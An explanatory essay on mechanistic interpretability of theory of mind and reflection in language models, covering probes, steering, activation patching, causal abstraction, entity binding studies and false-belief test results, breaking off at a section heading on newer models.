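# Can theory of mind and reflective reasoning in language models be explained mechanistically?

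## What would count as a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text. They answer many questions that seem to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know and to predict their behaviour from it. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, also stop partway through to re-examine earlier steps, which researchers call reflection. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such behaviour by the computations inside the network. Whether it can explain theory of mind and reflection depends partly on what we accept as an explanation.

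Anyone who has a language model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) can calculate every intermediate value between input and output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that these low-level facts account for everything the model does but give people no grasp of the principles behind it. Knowing the hardware, the program and the training objective doesn't help much either, since models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from these, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models*. So an explanation has to simplify, and the difficulty is telling whether a simplification is faithful or only plausible.

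### How a transformer produces the next token

Modern language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each piece a number. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and it then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

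Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block (FFN), which read from the residual stream and add their outputs back into it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this in two steps, slightly simplified here. The vector x first becomes x′ = x + (the sum of the heads' outputs), and x′ then becomes x′ + FFN(x′). Because the components' outputs are added to the stream, a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed to the final prediction.

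Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. A head computes a query vector at the position it is updating, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and the better the match, the more weight that position gets. The weights are proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is their dimension, and they add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Very roughly, the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a position can be found by, and the value is what gets copied. If "baseball" occurs earlier in a text, a head at the word "bat" can copy information from it, and the vector at "bat" may then lose its animal sense.

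Attention heads can fetch information only from earlier positions, so when a story comes before a question about it, the vectors at the story's tokens cannot depend on the question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, think models therefore learn to store information at the story's tokens in a form that later tokens can find, whatever the question is.

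After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in this way. Developers train it further to make a chat assistant or a reasoning model, but the loop stays the same. A one-word answer about what a character believes needs a single pass through the layers. A chain of thought may need thousands, and each token the model writes becomes input to every later pass. A mechanism for the one-word answer can therefore be found within one pass, but an explanation of reflection has to cover a process that runs partly through the model's own text.

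### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the task the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve the task, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's own example, a cash register's task is addition, which is why the order of the items does not affect the bill. Someone could know this without knowing how the machine carries digits (the algorithmic level) or whether it uses gears or chips (the implementation level).

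In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models and show that even the top level can explain some behaviour. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The likely reason is that "30" is more common in ordinary text, and a system trained to predict text does better when the right answer is probable. This explains the error without looking inside the model, but it leaves open how GPT-4 counts.

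A false-belief task asks what someone thinks or will do when that person's belief differs from the facts. At the computational level, the correct answer for a moved object is the place where the person last saw it. A model could reach that answer with several algorithms. It might keep a separate record for each character as it reads the story, reconstruct who saw what once it reaches the question, or merely associate the character's name with the first place mentioned near it. These algorithms all give the same answer on simple stories, so behavioural tests mainly provide evidence about the computational level, though the pattern of a model's errors can rule out some algorithms. Even if a written chain of thought seems to describe the algorithm, it counts as behaviour until someone shows that the internal computation follows it.

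Evidence from inside the network starts at the lowest level of explanation, implementation. Ku and colleagues place the swapping of internal states at this level, and a finding such as "layer 20 matters for this answer" stays there until somebody connects it to a step in a procedure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also distinguishes studying what a model's states represent from studying the algorithm that operates on them. Finding a feature, meaning a direction in internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, belongs to the study of representations. An algorithm may use the feature, but finding it reveals little about how the algorithm works. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Still, a claim to have explained theory of mind or reflection is a claim about the algorithm, and it needs support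 from evidence at the implementation level.

### Probes, steering vectors and interchange interventions

Tools for studying a model's internal activity differ in the strength of the claims they support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung is correlation, the second is the effect of an intervention, and the third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next rung up. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines to carry out a harmful request.

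A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. If a probe can identify from one layer's activity which prompts the model refused, that layer contains information about refusal. This doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal or that any later layer uses the information. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects both the probed layer's activity and the refusal.

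With a steering vector, the researcher adds a direction to the internal activity and watches the output. If refusals become more frequent, then that direction can change the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. Whether the model relies on the same direction when it refuses without help is a further question. In practice these two kinds of evidence do come apart. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe read a concept accurately and steering along the same direction failed to change behaviour reliably. The opposite worry is that a large enough push may put the network into a state that no real input would ever produce, so that the resulting change reveals little about its normal working. (Features also come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many, and the same cautions apply to them.)

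An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces part of the internal activity on one input with the same part from a run on another input. The replacement is therefore a state that the network does compute. Interchange interventions are on the same rung of Joshi and colleagues' ladder as steering, since both are interventions. They give stronger evidence because a researcher with a hypothesis about what the state carries must predict a specific new answer in advance. In one test by Prakash and colleagues, the original story should yield "coffee" and the second story "tea". They predicted that a swap at certain layers would yield "beer", because the state there encoded which drink to fetch and not the drink itself. The model did answer "beer", which neither unmodified run had produced.

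### A worked example

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how a model keeps track of which fact goes with which person, a simpler question than belief. In the sample prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. Asked where each lives, the model should answer Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob.

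They hypothesised that the state at the token "France" holds the country and a tag for "first pair", and that the state at "Alice" holds the name and a matching tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model would find the country whose tag matches hers. One can test the first part of this hypothesis as follows.

1. Run the model on the Alice and Bob prompt and save the residual stream at every token, in every layer.
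2. Run it on a second prompt of the same form, say with Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan, and save the same things.
3. Go back to the first run and replace the saved vectors at "France" with those from "Italy". Hold all the other vectors in the prompt at their saved values, so that the change cannot spread through them.
4. Ask where Alice lives, and where Bob lives.

The hypothesis predicts that after the swap Alice lives in Rome and Bob stays in Bangkok. If the state at "France" played no part, Alice would still live in Paris. If it held the content of the whole prompt, the swap would bring in Carol and Dan too. Feng and Steinhardt found the predicted pattern in LLaMA 30B. The likely answer for the first person changed to match the new country, and the answer for the second did not change. Neither prompt contains the word "Rome", so the model gets from country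 to capital after the swap. The patched state therefore carried a variable that later computation used.

So far this shows that the state carries the country. To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many prompts to estimate the difference between a "second pair" state and a "first pair" state. They added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the tags without changing the countries, so the model's answers should be swapped too. Swapping the tags on the names as well should make the names and countries match again and restore the correct answers. The table gives the share of answers that are correct according to the original prompt.

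| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When they replaced the estimated difference with random vectors, accuracy never fell below 0.97, so disturbance alone did not cause the reversal. I find the bottom row most persuasive, because two changes that each ruin the answers cancel out when made together, which is hard to explain unless the model matches tags.

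Any experiment of this type still relies on some assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated premises in interpretability research, lists several for patching, including that the swap does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.

### Causal abstraction

The tag hypothesis is a small algorithm, and the experiment compared how the algorithm and the network behaved under corresponding changes. Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a general method. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and makes matching interventions in both.

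Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a puzzle about shapes as an example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then checks whether the two variables agree. If the base input is triangle, triangle, square, pentagon, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "false". If we then set the algorithm's second variable to the value it has on a source input whose second pair is square, square, the output changes to "true". In the network, we run the base input and replace the state of the part we think holds the second variable with its state from the source run. If the network also outputs "true", the network and the algorithm agree on this intervention.

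The score, which the literature calls interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such interventions on which the algorithm and the network give the same output:

score = (interventions with matching outputs) ÷ (interventions tried)

If the score is 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network over the interventions tested. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that below 100% the abstraction is approximate, and the score measures how close it is. But even a wrong alignment may score about 50% on a true-or-false task.

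Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also note that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score reduces to ordinary agreement on inputs and outputs. A behavioural test measures only this agreement. Two algorithms can give the same output for every ordinary input but different outputs when someone sets one of their intermediate variables by hand, so the method can separate hypotheses that no behavioural test could.

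The part of the network that holds a variable need not be a neuron or a group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that in a network trained on a puzzle of this kind no set of individual neurons lined up with the algorithm's variables. Rotating the space of a layer's activity, so as to describe it along new axes, was enough to reveal them. (How much redescription one may allow before the match becomes trivial is in dispute.)

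### Prediction as the standard

A researcher can reach a high score by searching for an alignment on one narrow set of inputs, but that alignment may not hold on any others. A convincing analysis can also have a rival. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid but incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same model on the same task. They recommend choosing between explanations partly by their fruitfulness, meaning their success on data not used to build them.

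Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue, from the philosophy of computation, that an account of how a system does a task is most useful when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. Some evidence suggests that accounts of internal mechanisms can do this. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal variables with a known causal role to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, these variables predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. A good mechanistic explanation therefore lets a researcher predict the results of untried interventions and identify the inputs on which the behaviour will break down.

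Research on binding after Feng and Steinhardt shows how demanding this is. The prevailing account held that a model retrieves a fact by its place in the list. If a model is told that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, and is then asked who loves pie, the account predicts that it finds that pie belongs to the second pair and retrieves the second name. This explains what models do with two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of twenty. In the middle of the list, place accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour under intervention. They also compared the account's predicted probabilities with those of a small Gemma model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the account scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the candidates.

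They proposed that two further mechanisms work alongside place in the list, and they designed a test in which each mechanism would produce a different answer. Suppose the original list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The test patches the state at the last token from the second run into the first. If that state carries Ann's place in the second list, the answer will be "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name Ann, the answer will be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original list. If it carries a pointer directly to the item, the answer will be "pie". A model of the network that mixed all three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position, scored 0.95 on average.

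The pointer was the least intuitive of the three, and "pie" could also have meant that the state already contained the finished answer. So Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt to make Ann love cod, which was not in the original list. If the state contained the finished answer, the model would answer "cod", but a pointer to cod would fail because the list had no cod in it. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer in question, but it did one layer later, after retrieval.

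The mixed account also helps explain where the model makes errors. The signal for place is sharp at both ends of a list and blurred in the middle, so errors in the middle should land on neighbouring entries. The cases that no single mechanism explained did cluster near the right place. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the list with 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal for place nearly vanished in the first half, except at the first entry, and the signal carried by the name also weakened. They suggest this may be why language models tend to lose track of material in the middle of long texts.

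## What does it mean to say that a model has a theory of mind, or that it reflects?

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out. While Sally is away, Anne moves it under the couch. Someone then asks where Sally will look for it. If a language model answers "on the table", we might say that it has a theory of mind. That could mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

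| What someone may mean | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The model answers as a person with the ability would | Human-like answers across many varied stories, including stories in which Sally's belief is true |
| It has internal states that represent what Sally believes | A probe that reads her belief separately from the sandwich's real place, and interventions on that state that change the answer as predicted |
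| It works out the answer as people do | An account of how people do it, and signs that the model goes through the same steps |
| It understands or experiences other minds | For understanding, this depends on the definition; for experience, no agreed test exists |

Some of these claims can be true of a model when others are false. A model might represent Sally's belief and still wrongly answer "under the couch", because nothing connects the representation to its output. It might also represent her belief and answer correctly by a procedure no human uses. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), rate the behavioural evidence on theory of mind as extensive, but the evidence on internal states and their causal role as sparse.

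### Is useful prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs in the full sense if we can reliably predict its behaviour, over a wide range of situations, by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do that. On this view, a system needs no particular kind of internal state to have beliefs.

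In one of Dennett's stories, a Martian can predict human behaviour only by calculating the physics. A woman learns on the phone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and an Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and finds the Earthling's success miraculous. A researcher who has only a language model's weights is in the Martian's position. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that talk of beliefs and desires describes real patterns in human affairs, which persist through a great deal of physical disturbance.

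By this standard, a single correct answer about Sally is very little evidence. If it is useful to treat the model as knowing what Sally believes, doing so should also predict its answers about whether she will be surprised, what she would tell a hungry friend, and what Anne expects her to do. It is unclear whether models are that consistent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them and find the evidence inconclusive.

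Others set aside the question of whether models have real beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a model has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything. This way of talking is convenient, but like the intentional stance, it does not specify which algorithm the model runs.

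### Internal states that count as beliefs

On more demanding, representational views, a belief is an internal state that stands for something being the case and helps guide what the system does. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles in many of their theories. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. Researchers can look for such correlations with probes and test a state's effects with interventions.

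Chalmers also argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers therefore wants to interpret models in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition. The long-term aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. A toy log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

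A false-belief task requires still more structure, because features for Sally, the sandwich and the table could be active in any system that has processed the story. The model needs a state that distinguishes "Sally believes the sandwich is on the table" from "the sandwich is on the table", and assigns the belief to Sally rather than Anne.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions concern the model's own beliefs, so they test whether the model internally marks sentences as true or false and relies on those marks.

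Accuracy means that what we read from the state is mostly correct on questions the model ought to be able to answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. If true representations did nothing to explain a model's success, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. But in any usable set of test sentences, other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined other researchers' probes, trained on sentences like "Penguins can fly". The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly".

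Coherence means that the readings fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model won't assign high confidence to both. However, "most Westerners believe this" follows much the same pattern across statements as "this is true", so a probe could pass the test while detecting popular opinion.

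Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Otherwise we could not trust it on the interesting questions, the ones whose answers we don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly about what is useful to us. They also report some evidence that models fall short of it. In work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings.

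The use condition requires the model to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises you to take an umbrella out in the rain rather than a newspaper. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, we have evidence of use. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a noun from plural to singular inside the model, we know that "are" should become "is". But the effect a belief should have also depends on the system's aims. A liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but acts on them differently.

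The conditions also apply to Sally's belief if we change what accuracy means. The state should track what Sally has had the chance to learn, even when that is false. It should be coherent, so it should not represent Sally as believing the sandwich is both on the table and under the couch. The same method of reading the state should work in a different story, such as one about a clerk who has misplaced a file. And if we alter the state, the model should change its prediction about where Sally looks but still give the right answer about where the sandwich is. Without this control, we could not rule out that the intervention only changed what the model represents about the sandwich.

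### Matching behaviour and matching computation

A model could meet all these conditions and still work nothing like a person. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish matching behaviour from matching computation. A person observes an action A and infers the mental state M behind it by some computation f. A model reads about the same action and arrives at M′ by a computation f′. The model matches the person's behaviour if M′ = M, and the person's computation if f′ = f. A lookup table may give the same products as a person who multiplies, but it matches only the behaviour because it does no multiplication.

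Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models comes from treating these questions as one. People who say that models have it mostly cite human-like answers, while those who say that models lack it mostly cite wrong answers to altered stories and infer that the computation differs from the human one. Both can be right, and Hu and colleagues think that tests should target the computation. Some researchers use the term more narrowly still, to mean that f is theory-like, in that it contains a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions and runs that model backwards to infer a belief from an action.

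But nobody has established what f is. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, some psychologists think people apply a folk theory of how minds work, while others think people imagine themselves in the other person's place. A third group thinks people do both, using imagination for the quick cases. Hu and colleagues mention another possibility, that people sometimes go straight from visible cues to a mental state. Until psychologists settle this, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to compute the answer as people do. We have some reason to expect a difference, because children learn about minds partly through pretend play and shared attention, whereas language models learn almost entirely from text and need far more language than children do.

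Theory of mind may also not be a single ability. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reviews criticisms of the false-belief task as a measure of theory of mind in humans. The task also draws on other capacities, and people's scores on it are only weakly related to other measures that should correlate with them. Some researchers have concluded that "theory of mind" does not name a coherent ability even in people.

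An experiment by Rivière and colleagues suggests that models, too, can have some parts of theory of mind without others. In their stories, one character moves an object, sometimes without another character's knowledge. The model Olmo2 13b scored above chance overall when tested on where the second character would think the object was or look for it. The researchers also tested it on the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is. The model's answers still shifted with what the other character knew and with whether the sentence contained the word "thinks". Someone keeping a separate record for each character should not make this mistake. Scoring such a model as either having or lacking theory of mind would be misleading, and it would be more informative to ask which parts it has.

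The claim about understanding partly reduces to the claims already discussed. In a framework Keller and Eisenmann describe, a machine can understand by ability-based accounts, because it performs well, but fail to understand by model-based accounts, because its internal representations are inadequate. Even a complete account of how a model tracks beliefs would leave open whether it has experiences. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system could have theory of mind without being conscious, and that most animals do poorly at theory of mind but plausibly have feelings. A model's statements about its own experience are weak evidence, since its training text is full of people describing their inner lives.

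### Four senses of reflection

"Reflection" is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose that someone asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24, and it writes:

> 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, so 340 + 78 = 418. Wait, let me check that. 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. I wasn't sure about that step.

The trace shows only words that sound like second thoughts and a change in the answer from 418 to 408. We may also suspect that an internal check caused the change, and the last sentence looks like knowledge of the model's own state. Even the words and the change can occur separately. The model might have written "Wait, let me check that" and then repeated that 17 × 4 is 78, or it might have reached 418 in its working and given 408 as the final answer without comment.

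The model may have written "Wait" without any internal check having registered an error. Perhaps it has picked up a habit of writing "Wait" after any calculation and redoing it, and this time the second attempt happened to come out right and the model used the later number. One could still call this checking, as when a cautious person adds up every bill twice, but it would consist of ordinary multiplication done a second time in the text.

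To tell these cases apart, we could give the model the same working with 68 in place of 78. If "Wait" is just as likely after the correct product, an error signal did not prompt it. If "Wait" is much less likely, some internal state differs between the correct and incorrect products, and we can intervene on that state. The intervention has to change whether the model treats the product as wrong without changing the number it reads, because a model that reads 78 as 68 would have nothing to correct. If the model then continues to 418 with the wrong product still in the text, we have evidence for an internal check that causes the correction.

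Checking whether 17 × 4 is 78 tests a fact about arithmetic, so it would not amount to self-knowledge. "I wasn't sure about that step" is a claim about the model, and we can compare it with the probability the model gave to "78" when it wrote that number. If the probability was 99%, the claim is hard to take as a true report. If "78" was only slightly more probable than "68", the claim fits the facts, but the model may have made it because people often say such things after correcting themselves. It counts as self-knowledge only if the uncertainty itself led to the report.

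Researchers have tried to test for this kind of dependence. In an experiment described by Van Duijn and colleagues, Jack Lindsey took a pattern that corresponds to writing in capital letters, added it to a model's activity, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials its answer fit the pattern, for example by mentioning an overly intense, "high-volume" concept. In another study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. But when researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. If models have this ability, it seems to be narrow and unreliable.

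Psychologists distinguish monitoring, in which a system assesses its own processing, from control, in which it acts on that assessment. The distinction is useful for reasoning models too, because a model could detect that a step is wrong without changing its answer. The check can also happen outside the model, for example when a program runs code the model has written and returns an error message. The model may well revise its code in response, but the model and the program have then caught the mistake together.

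### What follows from token prediction, and what from a test score

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a popular argument that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. He points out that we only ever ask a model how a given piece of text is likely to continue, even after fine-tuning. If he is right, a bare model presumably has no theory of mind either, and most of this discussion would be unnecessary.

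Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we form true beliefs in many areas because doing so helps us reproduce. Likewise, a model that keeps track of what Sally saw will predict the rest of many stories better than one that doesn't. "It predicts the next token" describes a model at Marr's computational level but doesn't specify the algorithm. The argument fails for reflection in the same way. A model that is more likely to write "Wait" after wrong sums than after right ones must have something inside it that distinguishes them, even though "Wait" is only a predicted token.

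This reply shows only that a next-token predictor could track beliefs or check its work. If a simple association predicts the text nearly as well, training may never produce these abilities. The reply also doesn't address sceptics' other grounds for denying that models understand, such as the lack of any link between the models' words and the world.

The opposite mistake is to infer the ability from the score. After GPT-4 did well on false-belief tasks, the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded, controversially, that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tasks do not measure it in people. Hu and colleagues answer this kind of dilemma with the example of a hypothetical robot. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead. If the child sees the reflection and touches their own forehead, researchers infer that they recognise themselves. An engineer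 could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. We trust the test with children because we have no reason to think anyone has given them such a rule.

We often cannot rule out something similar with language models. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually found there.

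Failing a theory-of-mind test doesn't settle whether a model has the ability, any more than passing does. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing, so that failing a single task that humans pass would prove a model lacks the ability entirely. A child may fail a false-belief task because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a base model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still give the correct next word, "table", a higher probability than "couch".

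## How well do models pass tests of theory of mind, and what can the tests show?

Most tests of theory of mind in language models derive from two kinds of false-belief task that psychologists devised for young children in the 1980s. The story of Sally and her sandwich is one kind, the moved-object task. Besides asking where Sally will look, careful experimenters check that the child has followed the story. In the version in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, the child also had to say where the object was at the beginning and where it was now, and a correct prediction counted only if both answers were right.

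The other kind uses a mislabelled container. A child sees a Smarties box, says what is probably inside, opens it and finds something else. The experimenter closes the box and asks what another person, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what she has just learned. Children develop this ability between about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

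To test a language model, researchers write the story as text. Some then ask the model a question and read its reply. Others end the text with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks that the cat is in the", and compare the probabilities the model gives to "basket" and "box".

### GPT-3.5 and the transparent bag

Early in 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", to which it assigned a probability of 99%.

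In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 hardly changed its answer.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
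| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

With the transparent bag, the result also depended on the wording of the last sentence. When the story ended "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5's result was 58% for "popcorn" and 36% for "chocolate". Ullman first reported "chocolate" for this ending too, but later traced that result to an accidental double space in the prompt. An answer that can change because of a stray space is poor evidence that the model keeps a stable record of what Sam believes.

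Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh an average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the small products, rather than credit it with 99% success at multiplication.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a model can give a wrong answer about the bag for reasons other than a failure to attribute beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps, each testing one hypothesis about the error. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. A model that misses this inference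 could still attribute beliefs correctly once it knew what Sam had seen.

People also find the altered stories hard. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave 757 people stories with this type of alteration, and they failed on half of them. The GPT models also did poorly. But GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored close to the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, as people did.

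*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) made the test much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts about these eight stories correctly. Random guessing between two answers would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which the published version compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

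Strachan and colleagues also found a case in which a low score was misleading. In one of their stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that this wasn't stated in the story. But when they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. It had apparently made the inference but not committed to it in reply to the first question.

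### Forty-one open models

Studies of one or two commercial models can't show which properties of a model matter, and companies often withdraw the models later. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away during the move in the false-belief versions and present in the true-belief versions. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence about what David thinks ("David thinks the wine is in the") or where he looks. The researchers also varied which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Twelve stories in 16 versions each gave 192 passages.

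For each passage they computed the log odds of the two locations:

log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

Here "start" is the original location and "end" is the new one. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are log 4, or about 1.4. The value should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log odds shifted reliably in the right direction between the two versions. A model could meet this standard without answering correctly, for example by favouring "garage" in both versions but less strongly when David is present. The best models favoured the correct answer on 74.5% of passages, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

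Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The trend was loose, since the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat one with 32 billion. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive to knowledge, but the best reached only 73.4% accuracy.

Both people and models chose the original location more often after "David thinks" than after a sentence about where David looks, perhaps because we tend to say "he thinks" when we suspect he is wrong. This effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, but the effect of what David knew was larger in people than in any of the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the association with "thinks" from word statistics, but that keeping track of what David knows may require a representation of the whole situation.

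These models are small by 2026 standards, and the test did not let them write a chain of thought before answering. The 74.5% therefore does not show what the strongest models can do.

### Newer models

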